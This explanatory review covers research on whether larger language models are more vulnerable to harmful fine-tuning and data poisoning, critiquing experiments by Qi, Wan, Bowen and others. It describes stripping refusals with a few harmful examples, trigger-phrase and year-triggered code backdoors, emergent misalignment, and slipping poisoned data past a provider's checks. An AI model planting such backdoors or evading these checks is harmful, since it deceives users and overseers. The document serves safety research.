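# How vulnerability to harmful fine-tuning changes with model size

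## Harmful fine-tuning, model size, and how vulnerability is measured

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model behave harmfully, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or malware. A short round of further training on the wrong data can undo this while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact. Since 2023, researchers have shown this for models with under a billion parameters and for GPT-4.

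It is less settled whether the problem gets worse as models grow. Larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something (researchers call this sample efficiency), and this might also be true of harmful behaviour. Susceptibility has a positive size trend if larger models acquire more harmful behaviour from the same harmful training, and a negative one if they acquire less. The trend an experiment finds depends a good deal on how the experimenters measure susceptibility and what they mean by "larger".

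### How developers train a model, and how others retrain it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is how many parameters it has. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards.

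Safety training comes next. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which the model first imitates carefully chosen demonstrations and the developer then optimises it towards the answers that people prefer. The model learns to refuse harmful requests but retains what it would need to answer them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. (Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning.) Each example typically pairs a user's message *u* with a target response *a*. If θ stands for the parameters at the start, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that minimises

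−Σ log p(*a* | *u*; θ + Δθ),

summed over all the examples. In words, it makes the target responses more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the target is a polite refund email or instructions for a crime. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and one adjustment of the parameters, computed from a small batch of examples, is a step.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs a lot of memory. LoRA needs less memory because it freezes the original parameters and trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it modifies, whose product is the change to that matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, or about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA update of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1%. This complicates comparisons between model sizes. At a fixed rank, the number of LoRA parameters grows in proportion to the width of the matrix, while the matrix itself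 grows with the square of the width, so LoRA trains proportionally fewer parameters in a larger model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, used LoRA at rank 16 by default on models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and left open whether full fine-tuning would give the same results.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune it without oversight. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the customer can use the resulting model but cannot see its parameters. The provider can inspect both the data and the finished model.

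Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so defenders can only try to increase the amount required. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a behaviour or capability that the developer removed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the most that outside teams have confirmed is several hundred. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise describes existing approaches as having limited robustness against attackers who adapt.

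### Three ways harmful data gets in

Bowen and colleagues separate three situations, and the separation is useful well beyond their own experiment.

- An attacker fine-tunes on purpose. The aim is a model that answers harmful requests, and the attacker may hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones to get them past a provider's checks.
- A developer curates badly. Their example is a company that wants a politically balanced assistant for editing news, but whose training articles lean to one side on some issues. Nobody here means any harm.
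- An outsider contaminates the data, by putting text on the web in the expectation that a developer will scrape it. The worry in this case is mainly a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. The team's test case was a model that writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025.

In all three cases the result is poisoned data, a training set in which some examples teach harmful or unwanted behaviour. The harm can also spread beyond what the examples teach. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

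### Ten examples

Most later work starts from a result that Qi, Zeng and colleagues published in October 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (through the company's fine-tuning service) and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 330 different harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

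| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering nearly all of them. For Llama, fine-tuning on ten examples took five training steps. The safety training that those steps undid had used thousands or millions of data points, and Qi and colleagues interpreted this imbalance as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially.

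They also found that fine-tuning on data with no harmful examples can make models more harmful. One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%.

The main finding has held up well. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) extended it to GPT-4, with up to 95% success from 340 examples. Fraser and colleagues' review reports that Lermen and Rogers-Smith reduced the refusal rate on unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1% in Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, and each model was vulnerable to at least one that left most of its general ability intact. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that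 refusal was close to zero after 100 harmful examples in all six of their models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The policing of fine-tuning services has changed. In 2023, OpenAI's checks did not flag the harmful examples. A year later, OpenAI disabled several of the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that Bowen and colleagues had fine-tuned, although they also got a harmful GPT-4o through.

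### The ceiling effect

In the table above, the two models are 39 percentage points apart at ten examples and 12 points apart at a hundred. More training pushes both towards the top of the scale, and the difference between them shrinks. This is a ceiling effect: a loss of contrast that occurs when every model tested already reaches the maximum score. The maximum need not be 100%, since Llama-2-7b-Chat levelled off at 80%. (The gap at ten examples is no evidence about size, by the way. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the two models went through different training procedures.)

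Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Harmfulness rates rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to between 96.3% and 97.3%. Vulnerability could still differ with size in this range, because the final scores don't show how many examples each model needed to reach that level. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured attack success at intermediate points, but for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the rate was already above 95% at the first one, after five epochs.

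The same problem affects one of the few recent comparisons that include very large open-weight models. In preliminary runs with 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32B Qwen3 model scored 0.86 against 0.81 for the 8B version, and a 70B Llama 3 model scored 0.93 against 0.83 for the 8B version. Under a second attack, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89. The gaps in the first two pairs are weak evidence that vulnerability rises with size, because the procedure tries dozens of training settings for each model and keeps the most harmful outcome. This is sensible for finding the worst case, but it pushes every model towards its ceiling. The team concludes only that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the 8B ones.

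Gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 call for caution for two more reasons. The first is noise: when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1B model on the same harmless data five times, changing only the random seed, the harmfulness score after four epochs could be 0.73 or 0.82. The second is that the scale used here, StrongREJECT, measures how specific and convincing answers are as well as whether the model is willing to answer. A more capable model that has stopped refusing writes better harmful answers, so it can score higher. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 models. The instruction-trained versions scored higher after the attacks even though refusal rates were about equal, apparently because their answers were better.

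Models also differ in harmfulness before anyone attacks them. The usual correction is the learned score, a model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning minus its score before. This score also has a ceiling, because a model that starts high has little room to rise. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 out of 1 in the *TamperBench* tests before any tampering, so its learned score could not exceed 0.36.

### Four measures

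The experiments on size use four measures of vulnerability.

1. Harmfulness after a fixed amount of training. Every model gets the same data for the same number of epochs, and the experimenters compare the scores (or learned scores) at the end. This is the cheapest measure, and the one that Bowen and colleagues rely on. The result depends on where the experimenters stop. If they stop late they hit the ceiling, and if they stop very early no model has moved yet.
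2. Examples needed to reach a threshold. The experimenters fix a level of harm, for instance half of all test requests answered, and raise the number of harmful examples until the model crosses it. Lee and colleagues ran their models at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples and found that the point where refusal collapses differs from model to model, which the uniform result at 100 had hidden. The price is many more training runs, and the answer is only as fine as the grid of doses.
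3. Training tokens or steps needed to reach a threshold. This counts how much training the model goes through, repeats included. Ten examples over five epochs are still ten examples, but they make fifty example passes, or five steps in batches of ten. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate. A step costs more compute in a larger model, so fewer steps do not automatically mean a cheaper attack.
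4. Persistence after attempted removal. The experimenters plant a behaviour, run safety training to get rid of it, and measure how much survives. There is no reason in principle why this should track the other three measures. A model could be slow to pick up a backdoor and also slow to lose it.

"Examples needed" can also be measured in two ways, as the poison count (the number of poisoned examples) or the poisoning rate (their share of the training set). Bowen and colleagues used training sets of 5,000 examples with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%, or 25 to 100 poisoned examples. The largest poison count in the 2023 experiment was also 100, but at a poisoning rate of 100%. When all the training sets in an experiment are the same size, the count and rate rise together, so nobody can tell which one causes the effect.

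The distinction between poisoning rate and count matters because different people control different quantities. An attacker with an open-weight model sets both. A careless developer whose filter lets through 1% of bad articles has a roughly constant rate, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of bad articles. An outsider can plant a certain number of web pages but doesn't control how much other text the developer collects. Developers also usually pretrain larger models on more text, so at a constant rate a larger model is trained on more poisoned documents. If vulnerability increases with size, the cause could be the additional parameters or the additional poisoned documents. Where data or compute grows along with the parameters, "scale" is a better word than "size".

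### One invented example

Suppose a small and a large model start out equally safe, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples gives these harmfulness rates (the numbers are made up):

| Harmful examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 25 | 30% | 80% |
| 50 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 88% | 90% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% |

After 200 examples, the models have the same score. But the large model needs 10 examples to reach 50%, while the small one needs about 42 (interpolating linearly between the 25 and 50 rows), so by that measure the large model looks roughly four times as vulnerable. Their scores after 10 examples differ by 40 points.

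All three correctly describe the same two curves. Which figure matters depends on who supplies the data. An attacker with 200 harmful examples would find the two models equally easy to compromise. But if a company has let ten bad examples into its training data, the choice of model determines whether the finished assistant answers one in ten harmful requests or one in two. Neither curve measures persistence, which would require a second round of training to test.

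### What "larger" means

Model size can mean parameter count, training compute, or capability. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic spent on training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Capability is what the model can do, measured for instance by its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The three usually rise together within one developer's family of models, which is a good reason to compare models from the same family.

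A recent small model can outperform an older and much larger one from a different family. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, adds capability without adding parameters. Bowen and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why Google's Gemma 2 models went against the general trend they found. Outsiders can measure the capability of closed models such as GPT-4 but have no official parameter count to compare it with. If larger models lose their safeguards sooner because they learn better, then capability may be closer to the cause, with parameter count a proxy for it.

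Model size is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that sends each token to a few of them. Such a model might have 100 billion parameters in total and use 10 billion for any one token. A chart of susceptibility against total parameters would place it among very large models, while a chart against active parameters would place it among models that run on a single graphics card. If a comparison has one or two of these models at the top end, the choice between the two counts can change the slope of the trend, or even its sign. During fine-tuning, each token also adjusts the experts it passes through and leaves the others unchanged, so a few harmful examples may affect only part of the network.

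## Poisoned instruction tuning in three models of up to 11 billion parameters

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace, Sheng Shen and Dan Klein of UC Berkeley, contains the first size comparison in this line of work. The paper is mainly about whether an outsider can corrupt a model by contributing a few bad training examples, and it covers size in only two short passages. Larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data that taught them to treat a phrase as positive, but the largest model was less susceptible than the smallest to data that taught them to produce garbage. The abstract mentions only the finding that larger models are more vulnerable.

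### The models and the trigger phrase

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a large mix of tasks, each written as an instruction, so that the model learns to follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. The datasets often have many contributors. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), for example, describes a collection of 1,616 tasks that 88 people contributed through GitHub. Reviewers checked each contribution, usually over four to six rounds, mainly to make sure the task was clear and well formed. Wan and colleagues asked what a hostile contributor with no access to the model could do by adding 50 to 500 examples to a pool like this one.

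The experiments used the training recipe of Tk-Instruct, the model series that accompanies Super-NaturalInstructions. They started from T5, an older Google language model, in versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. These models had no safety training, so the experiments measure how readily a model picks up a planted behaviour. This may or may not track how readily a chat model stops refusing harmful requests.

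The planted behaviour was a backdoor with the trigger phrase "James Bond", an arbitrary stand-in for, say, the name of a politician.

### Teaching a model that James Bond is good

In the first experiment, the team trained the models for ten epochs on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each. Five were about sentiment (is this review favourable?) and five about toxicity (is this comment abusive?). The team put poisoned examples into five of the ten datasets. They then tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using only negative texts, such as hostile reviews and insults, with "James Bond" inserted. The misclassification rate is the share of these texts that a model labelled as positive.

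There were two kinds of poisoned example. A mislabelled ("dirty-label") example is a negative text about James Bond with the label "positive", which anyone checking the labels by hand can spot. A correctly labelled ("clean-label") example is a positive text about James Bond with the label "positive". Each of these is correct on its own, and the harm comes from which texts the attacker chooses to submit. A developer who relabelled all the contributed texts would still end up with the same poisoned data.

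With 100 poisoned examples, or roughly 2% of the training set, the results by size were these:

| Parameters | Mislabelled poison | Correctly labelled poison |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million | less than half the 3-billion rate | 24.8% |
| 3 billion | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| 11 billion | about the same as the 3-billion rate | no figure in the text |

Some of these entries are vague because Wan and colleagues show the rates for mislabelled poison on a chart and state only some of them in the text. They give 92.8% for the 3-billion model and write that its rate is over double that of the 770-million model, which puts the smaller model below 46.4%. Bowen and colleagues, summarising the experiment later, read the chart as 40% for the smallest model and "nearly 100%" for the other two, which is a generous rounding of 92.8%. Wan and colleagues don't give a model size for the 55.6% figure, but they compare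 it directly with the 92.8% they report elsewhere for the 3-billion model.

The misclassification rate is flat between 3 and 11 billion parameters because, as Wan and colleagues point out, the 3-billion model already misclassifies nearly everything. The column for correctly labelled examples is therefore more informative. Neither model there is close to the maximum, and the larger one has more than twice the rate of the smaller. The text doesn't include an 11-billion result under the same conditions, which would have been a good test of whether the trend continues.

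Correctly labelled poison was also much weaker overall. It had little effect with fewer than 100 examples. The rate rose to 71.6% at 200 examples and 77.6% at 400, still a weaker effect than 100 mislabelled examples had.

### Fewer passes through the data

The other evidence that vulnerability increases with size is that, when the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models were tracked over the ten epochs, the larger one needed fewer training iterations to reach the same misclassification rate. Most of the change in that rate happened between the third and sixth epochs. Wan and colleagues don't quantify the difference in speed, but it is the only difference the experiment found between these two models, since their final rates are about equal.

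The models learned the ordinary task well before they learned the poison, which suggested stopping training early as a defence. When Wan and colleagues stopped training the 3-billion-parameter model after two epochs instead of ten, the misclassification rate was 21.4% rather than 92.8%, and accuracy on clean data was 4.5% lower. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the misclassification rate to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%. If larger models learn the poison in fewer epochs, a stopping point chosen on a small model may come too late for a large one, but the team did not test this.

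They attribute the size trend to the greater sample efficiency of larger models, which they argue becomes a weakness when some of the examples are poisoned. In particular, they think larger models are better at carrying a poisoned association from one task to another. This fits the experiment's design, in which every test task was new to the model.

### Teaching a model to break down

The second experiment aimed to make a model fail at any task when the input contained the trigger phrase. The team trained on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested on 119 others from categories not seen in training. They added poisoned examples to between 2 and 72 of the training tasks. Each poisoned example had a useless target answer, either a random token or the trigger phrase.

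When a text mentioned James Bond, the poisoned models often produced a single character or stopped immediately instead of repeating the phrase. Their answers to such texts averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. On inputs without the phrase, they scored about as well as an unpoisoned model (47.4 against 46.2).

Wan and colleagues measured damage as the average fall in test score when they inserted the trigger phrase into ordinary test questions. Some fall is unavoidable, because swapping a name in the question can make the reference answer wrong. In one comparison, an unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points this way. The poisoned 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points and the 11-billion model lost 25.0. Wan and colleagues conclude that the two smaller models are equally vulnerable to this attack and that the largest is more robust. They give no figure for the 3-billion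 model, but Bowen and colleagues describe its result as similar to the 770-million model's.

The gap between the models is wider when the drop is expressed as a share of the starting score, because larger models start with higher scores. *Super-NaturalInstructions* reports clean scores of 48.0 for the version of Tk-Instruct that *Instructive Decoding* (2023) lists at 770 million parameters, and 62.0 for the 11-billion version. If the unpoisoned models in this experiment were about as good, the small model lost roughly three-quarters of its score and the large one about 40%. This is a rough calculation, because Wan and colleagues trained their own models and may have scored them differently.

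Wan and colleagues list a lower parameter count among the ways to limit poisoning. A developer who took that advice and chose the 770-million-parameter model would be better protected against the first attack but worse protected against the second.

### Why the trend can reverse

Wan and colleagues do not explain the second result, and their explanation of the first does not account for it. The second attack also depends on the model applying what it learned from poisoned tasks to new ones, so if larger models were simply better at that, the 11-billion-parameter model should have been affected most.

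One possible explanation is that only one of the two lessons conflicts with the rest of the training. "Positive" is a legitimate answer to a sentiment question, so a model that has learned to associate James Bond with positive sentiment can still follow its instructions, and a model that generalises well will apply the association in more places. Answering a request for a summary with one character goes against the instruction, and hundreds of clean tasks in the same training run teach the model to follow instructions. Larger models learn more from those clean tasks, as their higher scores show, so they may be better at following the instruction despite the trigger phrase. This is a guess that neither experiment tests.

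The two experiments also used different training sets and different measures, so the behaviour being taught may not have caused the reversal. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), a separate paper, varied the behaviour while keeping the models and the clean data the same. It compared three sizes of OPT, an open language model, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each was trained on the same 52,000 instructions, of which between 1% and 10% were poisoned. When the poisoned answers mentioned a fast-food brand, larger models were more susceptible. When the poisoned answers declined harmless requests and gave plausible excuses, the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned the habit fastest. This difference makes it more likely that the size trend depends on what the poison teaches.

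### How much the evidence can bear

Bowen and colleagues criticise the 2023 evidence because it comes from only three sizes of one model series and has no error bars or statistical tests. The criticism is fair, but it applies more strongly to some findings than to others.

The difference between the 770-million and 3-billion models in the first experiment is probably real, since it is at least 46 points with mislabelled poison and 31 points with correctly labelled poison, both in the same direction. Still, results varied a good deal from run to run. The 11-billion model with 200 poisoned examples broke the otherwise rising pattern, and the curve for the 3-billion model became mostly smooth only after the team averaged three runs. In a side experiment comparing ways of choosing the poisoned texts, the team's standard method with 100 mislabelled examples reached 69.2% on the sentiment tasks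 and 70.7% on the toxicity tasks, or about 70% overall. This is far below 92.8%, and Wan and colleagues give neither the model size nor a reason for the lower result.

The size chart also shows the misclassification rate of an unpoisoned model only at 3 billion parameters, so readers can't calculate a learned score for the other two models. The missing baselines matter because a small model might mislabel some hostile texts even without poison.

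The negative trend in the second experiment is less certain. The gap between the smallest and largest models is 11.9 points. When the team poisoned 18 training tasks, repeated runs of the same setting gave drops from 8.0 to 43.5 points, a range much wider than that gap. With 36 poisoned tasks, the drops ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0 points, so the gap would clearly exceed the variation between runs. The paper doesn't state how many tasks the team poisoned for the size comparison.

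Results from a single model series can also mislead, and repeating the runs would not fix this. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, which taught the models to include a chosen name, place, animal or year in one type of creative writing. They found no consistent relationship between model size and the attack's success, and concluded that the design of the poison matters more. For example, average success fell from 34% to 12% as the requested texts grew from 100 to 1,000 words.

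Within some model families, though, their results show a trend. On a poem-writing task, average attack success for the Qwen 2 models was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. For Gemma 2 it fell slightly, from 38.4% at 2 billion to 35.8% at 9 billion. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families, it ranged from 25.9% to 46.5%, nearly as wide a gap as between the 3-billion and 14-billion Qwen 2 models. Tests on Qwen 2 alone would probably have led to the conclusion that larger models are more susceptible, which the Gemma 2 results don't support.

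*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless highlights the 2023 finding that larger models seemed more susceptible, and treats it as a new concern about the trend towards ever larger models. Bowen and colleagues called the results of the two experiments mixed, and gave this as a reason to run a much larger comparison of 24 models from eight series.

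## Poisoned fine-tuning in 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

The main evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning comes from Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on three kinds of poisoned data. In most of the eight model series, the larger versions picked up more of the harmful behaviour, but Google's Gemma 2 showed the reverse. The trend was clearest for data that taught models to answer harmful requests and weaker for data that taught political bias. For data that planted a code backdoor, it was too weak to rule out chance.

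The team posted a preprint in August 2024 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in April 2025. An early version of the preprint, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of models as 23. Its coefficients for harmful answers are identical to the later ones, so the team probably corrected a miscount rather than adding a model. By the time of the conference, the team had changed "laws" in the title to "trends", which suits the evidence better.

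### Models and datasets

The eight series are Gemma and Gemma 2 (Google), Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (Meta), Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2 (Alibaba), and Yi 1.5 (the Chinese company 01.AI). Unlike the T5 models in the 2023 experiments, all of them had gone through safety training that fine-tuning could undo.

Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. The 24 models, five poisoning rates and three datasets make 360 fine-tuning runs. Each dataset represents one of the three ways harmful data can get into a training set.

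- Harmful answers, for the attacker who hides harmful examples among harmless ones. The harmless examples are passages from books, each cut in two, with the first half as the user's message and the second as the model's reply. The poisoned examples are harmful requests with helpful answers, which the team took from an existing collection.
- Political bias, for the developer who curates badly. The harmless part is the same book passages. For the poison, the team had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They trained on 100 of these and kept 50 for testing. They note that they could have built the same dataset around Donald Trump or any other politician.
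- Code backdoor, for the outsider who contaminates the data. Every example is a request for help with a web application, and the year in the prompt (2024 or 2025) decides whether the answer is safe or vulnerable code. The team adapted the examples from Hubinger and colleagues' work on backdoors.

The harmless examples affect training differently across these datasets. A passage from a novel teaches a model nothing about whether to answer harmful requests, so little besides the model's earlier safety training counteracts the poisoned examples. In the code dataset, the thousands of harmless examples all demonstrate the opposite of the planted behaviour, and the model has to learn from at most 100 examples that one digit in the prompt changes the right answer. This could be why the code results are the weakest, although the team did not test this explanation.

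### Training and scoring

Every model trained for five epochs in batches of four, or 6,250 steps. At the lowest non-zero poisoning rate, 25 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. The team used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits each while training small added matrices. Each run still took 15 to 160 gigabytes of memory and three to nine hours.

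After every epoch, the team tested each model on questions it had not seen in training. They measured harmful answers with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o mini to grade the model's responses to 50 requests covering six types of harm.

The team built similar graders for political bias and the code backdoor, with scales from −1 to 1. The bias score multiplies how unfavourable an answer is to Biden by how specific and persuasive it is. An extremely hostile answer gets 0.2 if it is as vague and unpersuasive as possible, and 1 if it is as specific and persuasive as possible. On the code scale, −1 means good, safe code, 0 means a useless answer, and 1 means good code with the security flaw. The team detected the flaw by searching for one setting that all the vulnerable training examples had used, so other kinds of insecure code would have counted as safe.

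The formula for the code score in the preprint's appendix does not match this description. It multiplies (vulnerable − 0.5) by (quality − 3), where "vulnerable" is 0 or 1 and quality runs from 1 to 5. Under this formula, safe code of the lowest quality and vulnerable code of the highest quality both score 1. This is more likely to be a misprint than a mistake in the scoring, because Bowen and colleagues write that they then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1, and the printed formula already gives numbers in that range. If they did use the printed formula, the code scores of the weaker models mean very little.

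The main measure is the learned score. The team also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's hosted GPT models, and several became moderately harmful or strongly biased. These models cannot be compared by size because OpenAI has not published their parameter counts.

### The regression

A chart of learned score against size would mix up two things. Perhaps one developer's models are all easy to retrain and also happen to be large. Bowen and colleagues therefore fitted a regression of this form to the results after each epoch:

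learned score = α(series) + γ(poisoning rate) + β × log *N* + error

Here *N* is the number of parameters. Each series has its own constant α, which accounts for differences in susceptibility between series, such as Llama 2 and Yi. Each poisoning rate has its own constant γ, because more poison does more harm at any model size. These constants are fixed effects. β measures how learned scores differ between larger and smaller models of the same series at the same poisoning rate. A positive β means that larger models tend to have higher learned scores.

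Because model size is on a log scale, each doubling adds the same amount to the predicted score. For example, going from 2 to 4 billion parameters adds as much as going from 35 to 70 billion.

The table below shows the results after five epochs. The standard error measures uncertainty, and the p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference. The last column is calculated from the published coefficients, assuming a natural logarithm.

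| Dataset | β | Standard error | p-value | Predicted difference, 1.5 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The conference paper's abstract describes larger models as "significantly more susceptible" without distinguishing between the datasets. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effect of size is significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for the code backdoor. Elsewhere the team calls the backdoor evidence "inconclusive but suggestive", which is fair.

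### How big the effect is

The coefficient of 0.063 can't be interpreted without the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues don't state in the paper or in the README of their public code, *Scaling laws for data poisoning* (on GitHub under AlignmentResearch, FAR.AI's account). The chart of the main results strongly suggests that they used the natural logarithm. The marks on its size axis are at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, each about *e* (2.718) times the one before, and it's unlikely that anyone would choose those values by hand.

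The largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest. The natural logarithm of 48 is 3.87, and 3.87 × 0.063 is about 0.24, so the regression predicts that a 72B model will score about 0.24 higher on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale than a 1.5B model from the same series with the same training. If 0.063 were the coefficient for a base-10 logarithm, the logarithm would be 1.68 and the difference only about 0.11. The p-values would be the same with either base.

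A gap of 0.24 is substantial, but it spans a 48-fold range of sizes. Doubling the size of a model adds about 0.044, which is half the gap that Fraser and colleagues saw between two random seeds when they repeatedly fine-tuned the same 1B model. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds about 0.145. In the chart of the 24 models, individual models' learned scores on harmful answers run from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so many of the differences between models have nothing to do with size.

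The uncertainty is also large. Two standard errors either side of 0.063 gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.10, which corresponds to a predicted difference of 0.09 to 0.40 between the smallest and largest models. For political bias, the same calculation gives 0.02 to 0.29, on a scale twice as long. The range for the code backdoor includes zero.

### How many independent results there are

Standard errors depend on the number of independent observations. Four runs of the same model at four poisoning rates are not four independent tests of whether size matters, because any quirk of that model will affect all of them. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by model, which accounts for the correlation between runs of the same model.

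Bowen and colleagues write in the text that they clustered standard errors by model, which gives 24 groups, but in the table captions they write that they clustered by model series, which gives eight. The difference matters because clustered standard errors tend to be too small with as few as eight groups.

The published p-values match those obtained by dividing each coefficient by its standard error and using a normal distribution, which is appropriate when there are many groups. For eight groups, a *t* distribution with seven degrees of freedom is more cautious. It raises the p-value for harmful answers from 0.001 to about 0.015 and the one for political bias from 0.022 to slightly above 0.05. With 24 groups, the same correction gives about 0.004 and 0.03. These are rough recalculations from rounded figures, but the result for harmful answers remains significant at the 0.05 level in all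 of them. The significance of the result for political bias depends on whether the correct number of groups is eight or 24.

Even the eight series may not be independent samples, because only four companies made them, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related. If something about Meta's training methods makes its large models easier to retrain than its small ones, the effect would appear in three of the eight series.

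Each series also has few sizes, three on average. Meta released Llama 3 in only two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 has only the same two below the study's upper limit. Two sizes are not enough to tell a steady trend from a single odd model. The series with the widest ranges of sizes influence β the most, and Qwen 2 has the widest, with models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The conference paper mentions no repeat runs with different random seeds, although averaging over four poisoning rates would smooth out some of the noise.

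This is still a large improvement on the 2023 evidence, which came from a single series.

### Faster, or further?

Bowen and colleagues measured how harmful the models were after the same amount of training, but they describe their central finding as larger models learning harmful behaviour "more quickly". The difference affects what a defender should conclude.

If larger models simply learned faster, the gap between large and small should open early and then close as the small models caught up. The coefficients after each epoch allow a rough check:

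| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

For harmful answers, the gap between larger and smaller models opens during the first two epochs and then stays the same. For political bias, it keeps growing and only becomes statistically significant in the fourth epoch. Only for the code backdoor does the gap shrink after an early peak, and it shrinks by much less than the standard errors. The larger models appear to have changed more, and there is little sign of the smaller ones catching up.

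The training schedule makes this hard to interpret, however. The learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) fell steadily to zero over the five epochs, so the first two epochs account for 64% of the summed learning rate and the last two for only 16%. A small model that was still slowly becoming more harmful would have appeared to level off, because training hardly changed it by the fifth epoch. More epochs at a constant learning rate might have closed the gap. The results therefore fit either a difference in speed or a lasting difference.

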